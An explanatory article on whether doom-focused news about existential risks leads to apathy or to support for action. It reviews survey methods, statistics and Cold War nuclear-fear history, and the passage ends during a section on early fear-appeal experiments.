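# Doom-Focused Media Coverage of Existential Risk and Its Effect on Public Support for Action

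## What counts as doom-focused coverage, apathy and support

Doom-focused coverage is news reporting that emphasises human extinction or the collapse of civilisation and says little about what could prevent it. Journalists have covered nuclear weapons, climate change and, in recent years, artificial intelligence in this way. Critics say that readers who hear often enough that the end is coming decide that nothing will help and give up. Defenders say that such coverage makes people demand action, since few voters press a government over a danger that seems remote.

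Both claims were made in the debate over "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 2017 magazine article in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described what severe global warming could do. Wallace-Wells defended the article by arguing that public complacency was a far bigger problem than fatalism, the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) reported. Sharon Dunwoody, who studied public understanding of science at the University of Wisconsin, told CJR that worry can change behaviour but that absolute terror can do the opposite. The argument over AI that flared up in September 2026 involves a similar disagreement. Rutger Bregman's *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026) appeared within weeks of Steven Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), which ran under the warning that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

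Both claims can be true. "Giving up" concerns what people believe they can achieve and whether they try, while "demanding action" concerns which laws they favour and how hard they push for them. An article could leave a reader more convinced of the danger and more willing to tell a pollster that a treaty is a good idea, but less hopeful that anyone will sign it and no more likely to act.

### Existential risk, and when coverage of it is doom-focused

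The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. *Existential Risk* (2013) kept the requirement of permanence and specified that the potential at stake is for *desirable* future development, so a species that survived in lasting misery would also have suffered an existential catastrophe. Headlines about the end of civilisation may refer to a collapse from which survivors could rebuild, which would not meet Bostrom's definition.

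A story can be alarming without being doom-focused. For example, two articles might both report that a panel of scientists puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at one in ten. The first then describes how people would die, while the second explains which measures would lower the risk, who opposes them and when the legislature votes. Both report the risk accurately and may frighten readers, but only the first is doom-focused, because it leaves out what could be done. This distinction is a matter of degree, and it is separate from accuracy, since a writer can wildly exaggerate a danger and still list remedies.

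Ereaut and Segnit (2006) gave an early description of doom-focused coverage in *Warm Words*, a British think-tank report on climate communication. They reviewed some 600 press articles, along with advertisements, news clips and websites, and found that the most common way of talking about climate change was "alarmist". It presented the problem as so immense that readers could do nothing about it, an implicit "counsel of despair". They analysed only the texts and did not measure what readers felt or did afterwards. They also found alarm alongside advice, in headlines offering twenty things you can do to save the planet. Such stories fall outside the definition of doom-focused coverage, whatever their tone.

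Counts of frightening stories therefore overstate the amount of doom-focused coverage. The Narwhal (2017), a Canadian news outlet, reported a finding by James Painter of Oxford's Reuters Institute that about 80% of coverage of a major UN climate assessment used a catastrophe frame and less than 10% used an opportunity frame. That 80% would include an article that frames warming as a catastrophe but spends half its length on a carbon tax.

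### Four meanings of apathy, and what support means

Critics who say that coverage causes apathy may mean any of four things. The first is low concern, meaning that people don't worry about the risk. The second is fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does can prevent the catastrophe. The third is low issue salience, meaning that the issue ranks low among the things people think about or vote on. The fourth is inaction, as when someone never donates, protests, writes to a representative or lets the issue decide a vote.

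A person can easily have one of these attitudes without the others. A fatalist may be very worried, and someone who trusts the government to handle the matter may be unconcerned without being fatalistic. Someone who expects the worst is not a fatalist if they think a treaty would avert it but doubt that governments will agree to one. *Framing the climate crisis*, a study of how journalists and interest groups responded to UN climate reports between 2013 and 2022, treats fatalism as a change in how people see a problem, from solvable to beyond human control. Everyday usage is looser. Inside Climate News, in *'Doomism' or Reality?*, describes climate doomism as the idea that the fight is already lost "so there's no point in trying", which combines a belief with a decision to give up. Someone can hold the belief and keep trying anyway, out of duty or habit.

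Psychologists usually study fatalism by asking about its opposite, efficacy, which takes three forms. Response efficacy is the belief that a given measure would reduce the danger, self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out oneself, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group can. An office worker may be sure that a test-ban treaty would work but see no way to influence whether one comes about.

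Policy support means only saying in a survey that one favours a given law or measure. Respondents give up nothing and commit to nothing by answering, and they are usually not told what the law would displace.

### From a news story to a law

For coverage to change policy by way of the public, several separate steps have to happen. Outlets publish a story, and some people see it. Some of them come to believe that the risk is real or larger than they thought, and this belief causes an emotion, usually fear or anger. They then favour a policy, rank it above other things they want, and act on that preference. Finally, lawmakers respond. This order is simplified, since fear sometimes comes before belief.

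Most people miss most news stories, and some practise news avoidance, deliberately limiting how much news they take in. If an article raises support for a treaty by 4 percentage points among its readers, and a quarter of the public reads it, national support rises by 1 point. That change is too small to distinguish from chance by comparing two ordinary polls of 1,000 people. Exposure to news is also hard to measure. Jerit and colleagues (2016) defend using people's own reports of their media use, but note that researchers have struggled with measuring exposure for decades and that some have wanted to abandon such reports altogether.

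Coverage may not change a reader's beliefs, either because the reader distrusts the outlet or because they already believed the claim. A reader can also accept that there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction without feeling afraid. Those who do become afraid may draw different conclusions about what to do. One person frightened by AI may want a ban, another may want their own country to build the technology before a rival does, and a third may conclude that it is too late for either. Researchers use the term "backfire effect" when a message moves people in the opposite direction from what its author intended, which is a stronger claim than saying the message had no effect.

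People can support a policy without making it a priority. A voter may favour strict controls on dangerous research but choose a candidate based on rents. Some psychologists propose a "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that worrying more about one threat leaves less worry for others. If it holds, alarming coverage of one risk could lower the priority people give another without changing their opinion about it.

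Some of the clearest evidence that messages fail comes from studies of whether they move people from opinion to action. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Donating is only one kind of action, and a costly one, so the messages might still lead people to act in other ways. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, looked at public, political and financial advocacy as separate outcomes, because a person who won't give money might still sign a petition.

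Public action may also fail to move a government, which answers to other voters and to industry and makes its own assessment of the danger. Coverage can also affect policy without first changing public opinion, since a minister who reads a front page may act before any poll has shifted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review, raises this possibility in discussing an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, in which stories about existential risk from AI raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. The review accepts the result as evidence against the idea that such stories distract individuals from present harms, but notes that it doesn't settle how they affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

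### What different kinds of evidence can establish

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different message and compare their answers. Random assignment means the groups differ systematically only in the message, so EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can treat a difference in answers as the effect of the message plus some random noise. This gives stronger evidence that an article *caused* a change than any other common method. But the setting is artificial, because participants read an article that they might never have opened, with nobody arguing the other side. Barabas and Jerit (2010) worried that such settings exaggerate the effect of a message, and tested whether survey experiments predict how opinion moves after actual political events.

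A larger difficulty is that most experiments measure opinion minutes after a single exposure. In *The Logic of the Survey Experiment Reexamined*, Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk (2007) argued that the political importance of a result depends on whether it lasts for weeks or months. Coppock took up that challenge in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, which examined how such effects fade. Doom-focused coverage also arrives day after day, and repeated exposure may not simply multiply the effect of one story. In research described by Penn State, people who saw threatening climate news daily became more likely over time to think that they could make a difference, a change that a single-exposure experiment could not have detected. The researcher Chris Skurka suggested that one possible reason is that people cope with an unpleasant feeling by persuading themselves that they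 have some control.

Another old worry is that participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. This appears to be a smaller problem than its reputation suggests. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis. The results did not change. They sometimes detected a difference only when they also paid participants to give the expected answer, and even then there was none on average. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the later evidence and judged that demand effects likely have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

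In a panel survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly, which shows who changed and in what order, for instance whether someone started reading about nuclear war before or after becoming afraid of it. Panels cannot rule out a third cause, such as a missile test that prompted both. Repeated polls use a new sample each time, so they track the public as a whole but not individuals. They can show that worry rose in the same month as coverage, but not whether the coverage or the events behind it caused the rise.

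The weakest study design simply correlates people's news consumption with their views. Worried people seek out alarming news, so heavy readers would be more worried even if reading had no effect. A correlation can also understate how much doom-focused stories increase fatalism, because readers driven to despair may stop following the news, which leaves a more hopeful audience.

Selection of this kind also affects surveys taken before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports one such survey, from a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The survey sensibly measured perceived risk and the priority of reducing it separately. But its respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and there was no randomly assigned control group that didn't attend.

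Wording is a problem for every method, especially when people read polls by different firms as a trend. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of Americans in which 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These shares add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least one in twenty agreed with both. Some may hold a subtle view, but others probably tend to agree with any statement they are shown, and a question asking for a probability from 0 to 100 would have produced different results. In the same survey, 72.4% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world today, but this doesn't measure salience, because the question itself had just brought the issue to mind. To measure salience, pollsters ask people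 to name the most important issue without offering a list.

### Effect sizes, and how to read a "null" result

Researchers report the size of an effect in two main units. A percentage-point effect is a subtraction: if 60% of one group favours a law and 64% of another does, the effect is 4 points. (In relative terms that is a rise of nearly 7%, which is why "per cent" and "points" should not be mixed.) For answers on a scale, such as worry from 1 to 7, they often use Cohen's d:

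d = (average with the article − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If the article raises average worry from 4.5 to 4.8 and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.2. By a rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the two groups overlap heavily. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read the article will be the more worried about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the article had no effect. The same result can look small or large depending on the units. A rise from 60% to 64% corresponds to a d of only about 0.08, but a shift of 4 voters in every 100 can decide a referendum.

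Now suppose that those percentages come from an invented experiment in which 1,000 people read an alarming article and another 1,000 do not. Support for a law is 64% among the readers and 60% among the others. Different random samples would have given somewhat different figures, and the standard error expresses by how much:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0217, or about 2.2 points

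Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval runs from about −0.3 to +8.3 points. Because it includes zero, a researcher following the usual convention reports no statistically significant effect, and a journalist may report this as "alarming article fails to change minds".

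The data do not support that headline. A true effect of 8 points fits them as well as zero does, and an effect of 4 points fits better than either. The data do count against a backfire, because a fall in support of more than about 0.3 points lies outside the interval. So a "null" result can be rather informative about whether alarm reduces support even when it is useless for deciding whether alarm increases it.

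The invented study was too small. With 1,000 people per group, researchers would detect a true 4-point effect less than half the time. To detect it four times in five, they would need roughly 2,300 per group, and for a 2-point effect, well within the range that Voelkel and colleagues found, about 9,300. Instead of recruiting more people, they could ask the question both before and after the article. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this approach on six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults, and recommend it for most purposes because it makes estimates more precise. In the invented case, if people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the interval around the same 4 points would shrink to between about +1.4 and +6.6, and the "null" would become a positive finding.

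## Nuclear fear and political action, 1945 to 1991

In the months after Hiroshima, scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb set out to frighten the American public. They wanted an international body to take control of atomic energy before other countries had bombs. Most experts expected Soviet physicists to catch up within four or five years, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, a history of nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

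### The atomic scientists' campaign

In *I'm a Frightened Man* (1946), Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* magazine that he was writing to frighten them. He had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and led wartime work on separating uranium, so readers had reason to take his fear seriously. Soon afterwards, the atomic scientists' new federation brought out *One World or None* (1946), a collection of essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described in his essay what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan.

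The campaign was alarming but not doom-focused, because the scientists named the remedy in the title of their book. They had some success in Congress, where they lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. In June 1946 the United States presented a plan for international control to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it and the talks failed.

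In *By the bomb's early light*, the historian Paul Boyer argued that the scientists had prepared the public for a different message. They had hoped that people frightened of atomic attack would seek protection from a world authority. Once relations with Moscow soured, politicians could use the same fear to argue for staying ahead in bombs and fighting communism everywhere.

The failure of international control is weak evidence about fear, though, since Stalin would probably have refused the American plan whatever American voters felt. Those voters may also have been calmer than the scientists hoped. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), a review of more than 50 studies of public reactions to nuclear war, Susan Fiske recounts that psychologists at first expected widespread fear of the bomb and worked to soothe it, but lost interest when the public turned out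 to be less worried than they had assumed.

### Narcotizing dysfunction and psychic numbing

In 1948 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton suggested that the news could keep people from acting. In an essay on mass communication, they described a citizen who reads about the problems of the day, discusses them, forms sensible opinions about what should be done, and mistakes all this for doing something about them. He also spends so much time reading and listening that he has less for meetings and campaigns. Lazarsfeld and Merton called this the "narcotizing dysfunction". They thought its existence could scarcely be doubted, but they presented no measurements and said its extent had yet to be determined.

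The narcotized citizen follows the news instead of taking political action, though he may care a great deal and believe that a treaty would work. A steady supply of hopeful news could satisfy him as well as grim news. The idea is hard to test with ordinary surveys because an interest in politics leads people both to follow the news and to take part, which could hide any tendency for following the news to replace taking part.

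The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had a different explanation, based on interviews with survivors of Hiroshima. In a 1964 article and in the book *Death in Life* (1968), he argued that survivors had coped by shutting down their feelings, which he called "psychic numbing". He later extended the idea to people who had never experienced a nuclear attack. Boyer (1984) sets out the reasoning in *From Activism to Apathy*. People can usually accept their own deaths because they expect something to live on, such as their children, their work or the natural world. A nuclear war would destroy all of it. Nobody can dwell on that and live normally, so people deaden their feelings about what they know. If Lifton was right, people who seem indifferent are suppressing their fear, and frightening them further could make them suppress it more.

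Boyer found the idea that the nuclear threat numbed people suggestive but thought it could not explain why public concern rose and fell. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Yet both superpowers went on building and testing weapons, so the threat that supposedly numbed people remained. Boyer pointed to changes in what people saw and heard. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 gave an impression of progress, and it moved nuclear tests underground, where they no longer spread fallout or produced pictures of mushroom clouds. Officials promoted nuclear power as a blessing, while nuclear strategy became too specialized for most outsiders to follow.

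The years before 1963 also provide evidence against the idea that frightening news generally produces apathy. Newspapers reported radioactive rain over Chicago and strontium-90 in milk, and bestselling novels described the end of the world. In the same period, campaigners built the first mass movement against nuclear testing, and by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to tests. But opposition to testing did not simply increase with fear. According to Boyer, it weakened when tension with the Soviet Union rose and strengthened when tension eased. Someone afraid of fallout could ask for an end to testing, but someone afraid of a Soviet attack might want more tests.

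American officials disagreed about how frightening stories affected people, and neither side had measured an audience's reactions. When the film *On the Beach* came out in 1959, ending with the last survivors of a nuclear war choosing suicide, the head of civil defence complained to the cabinet that it produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness" and discouraged preparation. The State Department and the US Information Agency worried that the film's emotional appeal might lead audiences to favour "radical solutions" such as banning the bomb.

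### The Freeze, 1980 to 1984

Fear returned around 1980, as détente collapsed and some officials in Ronald Reagan's administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was simple enough to explain in a sentence and put on a ballot.

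The freeze movement grew quickly. On 12 June 1982 a crowd that some estimates put at a million filled Central Park in New York and the streets around it. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that autumn, and all but Arizona approved it. The House of Representatives had rejected a freeze resolution in August by 204 votes to 202, but it passed one by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983, after Democrats had gained seats in the midterm elections.

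None of these votes stopped any weapons. The referendums were advisory, and the House had amended its resolution so that a freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate never passed a freeze resolution. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze and lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan, who opposed it.

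Distinguishing support for a policy from how much it matters to voters helps explain this sequence. Fiske reports that 77% of Americans favoured a mutual freeze, with few differences by age, sex, income or education, and that such support had held firm since 1945. The campaign therefore gave an existing majority something to sign and vote for. In choosing a president, however, voters had to weigh arms control against everything else, and in 1984 the economy was growing fast. Reagan had also softened his language about the Soviet Union by then, which made it easier to support both him and a freeze.

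Activists disagreed about the role fear had played. Helen Caldicott, who revived the group Physicians for Social Responsibility, toured the country describing what a warhead would do to whichever town she was speaking in. Thousands of people traced their activism to one of these speeches, which insiders called "bombing runs". Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued in *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) that the method had stopped working. They reported that the group's director had reached the same conclusion by 1984, after an audience member interrupted the speech to ask, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

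Sandman and Valenti expected a fear speech to stir committed activists to do more and to catch the attention of people who had given the subject little thought, but to push those who were already terrified or numb further into numbness. They believed that most Americans were numb by then, and they recommended anger, love, hope and small first steps instead of terror. They thought the Freeze had attracted millions in 1982 because it offered a credible hope, and that many left once they could no longer believe in it.

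Sandman and Valenti called this prediction a "wager", which is fair. Researchers had done almost no experiments on people who were already very frightened, partly for ethical reasons, and much of the evidence came from activists' impressions of their audiences. Adults told interviewers that they felt little fear of nuclear war, and Sandman and Valenti inferred that most people were numb and suppressing their terror. But people who weren't very afraid would have given the same answers.

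### The studies of "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film that showed a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and survivors falling ill. About 100 million people watched it. Fiske points out that the film did not address arms policy or anything citizens could do. It therefore closely fits the definition of doom-focused coverage. ABC had announced the date in advance, so psychologists had time to question people before the broadcast.

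Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, describe one of the better designs. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same respondents again afterwards, asking how much they thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent one. The study was a quasi-experiment because the researchers could not decide who watched, so viewers may have differed from non-viewers from the start.

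Across the studies that Fiske reviewed, the clearest change was that people reported thinking about nuclear war more after the film. But Schofield and Pavelchak found this increase among both viewers and non-viewers, and it faded after several weeks. Fiske concluded that the publicity around the film had a greater effect than the film itself. Overpeck (2012), a history of the broadcast, likewise describes weeks of media coverage and greater public involvement in the debate over nuclear policy. People who missed the film still encountered its subject in newspapers and conversations, so if the coverage affected both groups equally, comparing them would not reveal its effect.

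People came to expect less food, worse medical care, fewer survivors and a poorer chance of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war. Some reported more worry, especially those with less education, although not every study found this. Schofield and Pavelchak also recorded more hopelessness about nuclear war and a weaker wish to survive one, again among both viewers and non-viewers.

Fiske reports that study after study found the film had no effect on policy preferences about arms control or defence spending. The studies surveyed national, local and classroom samples, from minutes to months after the broadcast. The film also did not change people's trust in the government on war and peace, their estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war, or their belief in their own political influence. The last result counts against the charge of fatalism, because it suggests that people could feel more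 hopeless about what would follow a nuclear war without becoming less confident that they could help prevent one.

Fiske cites fourteen sources for the null finding on policy, but nine were conference papers or unpublished manuscripts and two were news reports. Small classroom studies could easily have missed a shift of 2 or 3 percentage points. Support also had limited room to rise, since 77% already favoured a mutual freeze. It had plenty of room to fall, however, and a large drop would have been hard to miss in so many samples.

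The film did not prompt a flood of letters or calls to the White House, Congress, the networks or the newspapers. Some people rang an antinuclear telephone number shown on television or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information. These inquiries do not settle whether Lazarsfeld and Merton were right. The two might have taken them as support for their idea, since the callers were learning about the problem and not yet acting on it, but asking for a leaflet can also be the first step towards joining a group.

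Granberg and Faye (1972), in *Sensitizing People by Making the Abstract Concrete*, found a somewhat different result with an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary about the victims of the two bombs. University of Missouri students who watched it became more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war. They also thought it would take greater provocation to justify such a war, and were prepared to tolerate fewer casualties. Fiske counts this study, too, among those that found no effect on policy preferences. That is true of arms control, but the students had become less willing to accept the use of nuclear weapons. Granberg and Faye tested them immediately after the film, and Boyer wondered whether the effect would last any longer than the caution of drivers who have just passed a bad accident.

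### Who became active, and why most people did not

Fiske's review describes an American public that was pessimistic about nuclear war but mostly took no political action. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and in a Chicago survey at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from around 40% in the 1950s. When interviewers asked what they felt, people mentioned fear, terror and sadness. Yet they seldom thought or worried about the subject, and most had never written to a representative, signed a petition or given money.

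In *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983), Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw looked for what set the exceptions apart by comparing the general public with antinuclear activists and with survivalists, who prepared to live through a war by building shelters and storing food. Activists thought that a nuclear war could be prevented but not survived, and survivalists thought the reverse. The table combines their results with Fiske's account of other studies.

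| | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists | Most Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of nuclear war | Higher than the public's estimate, in most studies | Relatively high | Fairly low |
| Can citizens help to prevent it? | Yes | No | No |
| Would they survive it? | No | Yes | No |
| Worry | More than average | Little | Occasional |
| Typical action | Writing, donating, protesting | Shelters, supplies, evacuation plans | None beyond stating an opinion |

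Activists were more pessimistic than other people about whether war would come, but more optimistic about what citizens could do. They held governments responsible for creating the danger but still thought citizens had a duty to reduce it. Survivalists held historical forces responsible. They were fatalists, but their fatalism led them to prepare privately rather than do nothing.

Other researchers found the same link between efficacy and activism. Wolf, Gregory and Stephan tested protection motivation theory (a model of how people respond to threats, explained in the next section) and found that people were readier to act against nuclear war if they felt politically capable and believed that political action worked. All these studies measured beliefs and activism at about the same time, so they cannot show which came first. Campaigning may also build confidence. Sandman and Valenti mention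 that people collecting petition signatures found passers-by more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before.

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, approached the problem through decision theory. They traced inaction to a sense that individual action makes no difference. A simple version of the reasoning is:

value of acting = (chance of war if one does nothing − chance of war if one acts) × harm of the war − cost of acting

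Suppose someone believes that the chance of war is one in three whatever they do. They would expect acting to take effort and bring no benefit, however terrible the war would be, so a more vivid description of the harm gives them no more reason to act. It does give more reason to someone who thinks that protest might lower the chance even slightly. This could explain why Caldicott's speeches inspired some listeners and left others asking what they could do. Fuld and Nevin concluded that teaching people about the nuclear threat was unlikely to work without an effort to build their sense of efficacy.

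Fiske gave a similar explanation, which made her unwilling to call the public irrational. Most people do little about most political issues, and they also doubted that they could influence nuclear policy. Some experts agreed with them. She warned her fellow psychologists, many of whom were activists, against assuming that everybody secretly shared their alarm. Her paper *People's reactions to nuclear war* (1987) likewise argues that activists differ from others in believing they can make a difference and in having the issue more on their minds, and that inaction over nuclear war resembles inaction over other issues. In 1992, Robert Schatz and Fiske used surveys from several countries to describe a rise and fall of concern within the 1980s. This pattern fits people responding to events better than it fits permanent numbness.

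Fiske's account needs fewer assumptions than Lifton's because it does not require a hidden terror that people fail to report. It also leads to different advice. Frightening people is dangerous if they are numb, whereas if they only doubt that they can help, a frightening message may do little harm but will achieve little unless it also gives them something to do. Fiske recommended pairing fear with actions that people could carry out and would expect to work, and she wanted the media to keep the issue in view.

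*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation from the period, complicates both accounts. It reports an experiment in which arousing fear increased activism among women and decreased it among men. Differences between subgroups often fail to replicate, so this single result calls for caution. The dissertation also reports that people's intentions to act depended directly on both denial and a sense of power over political events, so Lifton's idea may hold alongside Fiske's.

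### What produced the arms agreements

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. In July 1991 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut long-range weapons. These agreements went further than the Freeze had asked, and people have partly credited fear for them, in two different ways.

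The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that mass protest in the United States and Western Europe pushed reluctant governments into negotiation. The timing partly supports him. In November 1981, after huge demonstrations in European capitals, Reagan opened talks on intermediate-range missiles by offering to cancel new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. In April 1982, as the Freeze campaign was gathering strength, he declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

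Doom-focused coverage also reached leaders directly. Reagan watched *The Day After* at an advance screening in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to keep a deterrent as well as prevent a nuclear war, so the film did not turn him against his own arms build-up. That autumn, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues publicised "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause crop failures worldwide. Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, describes how they bypassed the usual scientific review to reach as many Americans as possible. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, says there is strong evidence that the theory influenced both Reagan and Gorbachev before their meetings in 1985 and 1986.

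An opinion paper titled *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* credits the theory of nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race, and widespread awareness of it with preventing any use of nuclear weapons since. The second claim is hard to accept as it stands, because governments had already gone 38 years without using them before anyone had heard of nuclear winter.

Two other explanations do not depend on public fear. Supporters of Reagan's policy say that the arms build-up and the missiles NATO began deploying in November 1983 gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Others give most of the credit to Gorbachev, who took office in March 1985, needed to repair a weak economy, and believed that the arms race was dangerous and wasteful. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles wait for limits on American missile defence,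 and the two sides reached agreement within the year.

Gorbachev's rise to power best explains why agreement came in 1987 and not in 1983. American support for a mutual freeze had been high for decades, and the movement was already shrinking by 1985, so neither can explain the timing. But protest may have helped to produce the proposal itself. The offer that Reagan made in 1981, partly to answer European protesters, was close to what Gorbachev accepted six years later. Historians cannot check what would have happened without the protests.

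### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

Research on public reactions to nuclear weapons declined when the Cold War ended. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) searched for everything published since then and found 256 suitable articles, many of them isolated studies that did not build on one another. The public also seems to have stopped thinking about the subject. *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (Lytle and Karl) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and concluded that most do not think about the risk of a nuclear attack.

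In January 2023, Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tested whether information about nuclear winter would change people's views. He recruited 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain through the online panel Prolific. Few knew much about nuclear winter. In both countries, more people said they had a good understanding of it from 1980s debates (9.1% of Americans and 5.4% of Britons) than from recent media or academic studies.

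Half of the participants in each country first answered questions about nuclear winter, then saw two infographics for a minute. The infographics summarised research suggesting that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years. Ingram told participants that scientists disputed the scale. The other half skipped this stage. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia detonated three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and rated several possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

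| | Supported a nuclear strike, without the information | With the information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (750 per group) | 158 (21.1%) | 131 (17.5%) | −3.6 points |
| Britain (750 per group) | 157 (20.9%) | 135 (18.0%) | −2.9 points |

Ingram expresses the falls in relative terms, as 16% and 13%, which makes them sound larger than a shift of about 3 people in every 100. He also describes all his results as statistically significant, but neither country's result is significant on its own. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 7.6 points to a rise of 0.4 in the United States, and from a fall of 6.9 to a rise of 1.1 in Britain. When the two countries are combined, support falls from 21.0% to 17.7%, and the confidence interval for that fall, 0.4 to 6.1 points, excludes zero. A minute of bleak information probably made people a little less willing to use nuclear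 weapons, much as the Hiroshima documentary had done half a century earlier.

The infographics may not be the only reason support fell. Before seeing them, the informed group had to estimate how many people would die of blast, radiation and starvation in a nuclear war. The other group did not, and thinking about that question could have changed some minds by itself. Ingram also asked both groups how much the risk of global famine had influenced their choices. Comparing the two groups' answers would have helped show why support fell, but he does not report them.

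Ingram emphasizes the larger falls in support for retaliation among supporters of the governing parties, from 24.6% to 15.8% among American Democrats and from 33.3% to 22.3% among British Conservatives. The British figures come from only 38 and 27 supporters of a strike, too few to rule out chance. The American result is stronger, but the decline was entirely among Democrats. Among other Americans, 62 people supported a nuclear strike without the information and 65 with it.

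## What experiments on frightening messages found, 1953 to 2018

Fiske advised pairing fear with actions that people could carry out and would expect to work. This matched what psychologists had learned from three decades of experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat. Few of those experiments concerned war, and more typical topics were smoking, dangerous driving and tooth decay.

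### The dental hygiene experiment

In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) divided 200 pupils at a Connecticut high school into four groups of 50. Three groups each heard a different version of a recorded 15-minute lecture on dental care, with slides. Every version gave the same facts about decay and the same advice on brushing. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate one described the same dangers more factually, and the minimal one rarely mentioned them. The control group heard a lecture about the human eye.

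The pupils answered questions about how they brushed their teeth a week before the lecture and again a week after. Janis and Feshbach counted how many pupils' answers had moved closer to the advice and how many had moved further from it.

| Lecture | Moved towards the advice | Moved away from it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28% | 20% | +8 points |
| Moderate | 44% | 22% | +22 points |
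| Minimal | 50% | 14% | +36 points |
| Control (the eye) | 22% | 22% | 0 |

The strong lecture held the pupils' attention and taught them as many facts as the others did. They rated it more interesting, but disliked it more and complained more about its content. When the pupils later encountered an argument against the lecture's advice, those who had heard the minimal lecture resisted it best.

Janis and Feshbach suggested that the strong lecture left pupils tense, and that advice about toothbrushes did not reassure them enough to relieve the tension. The pupils therefore had a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they described, including letting one's attention wander, turning against the speaker, and forgetting or denying the message. Lifton later made a similar argument about nuclear war, but he did not have a control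 group.

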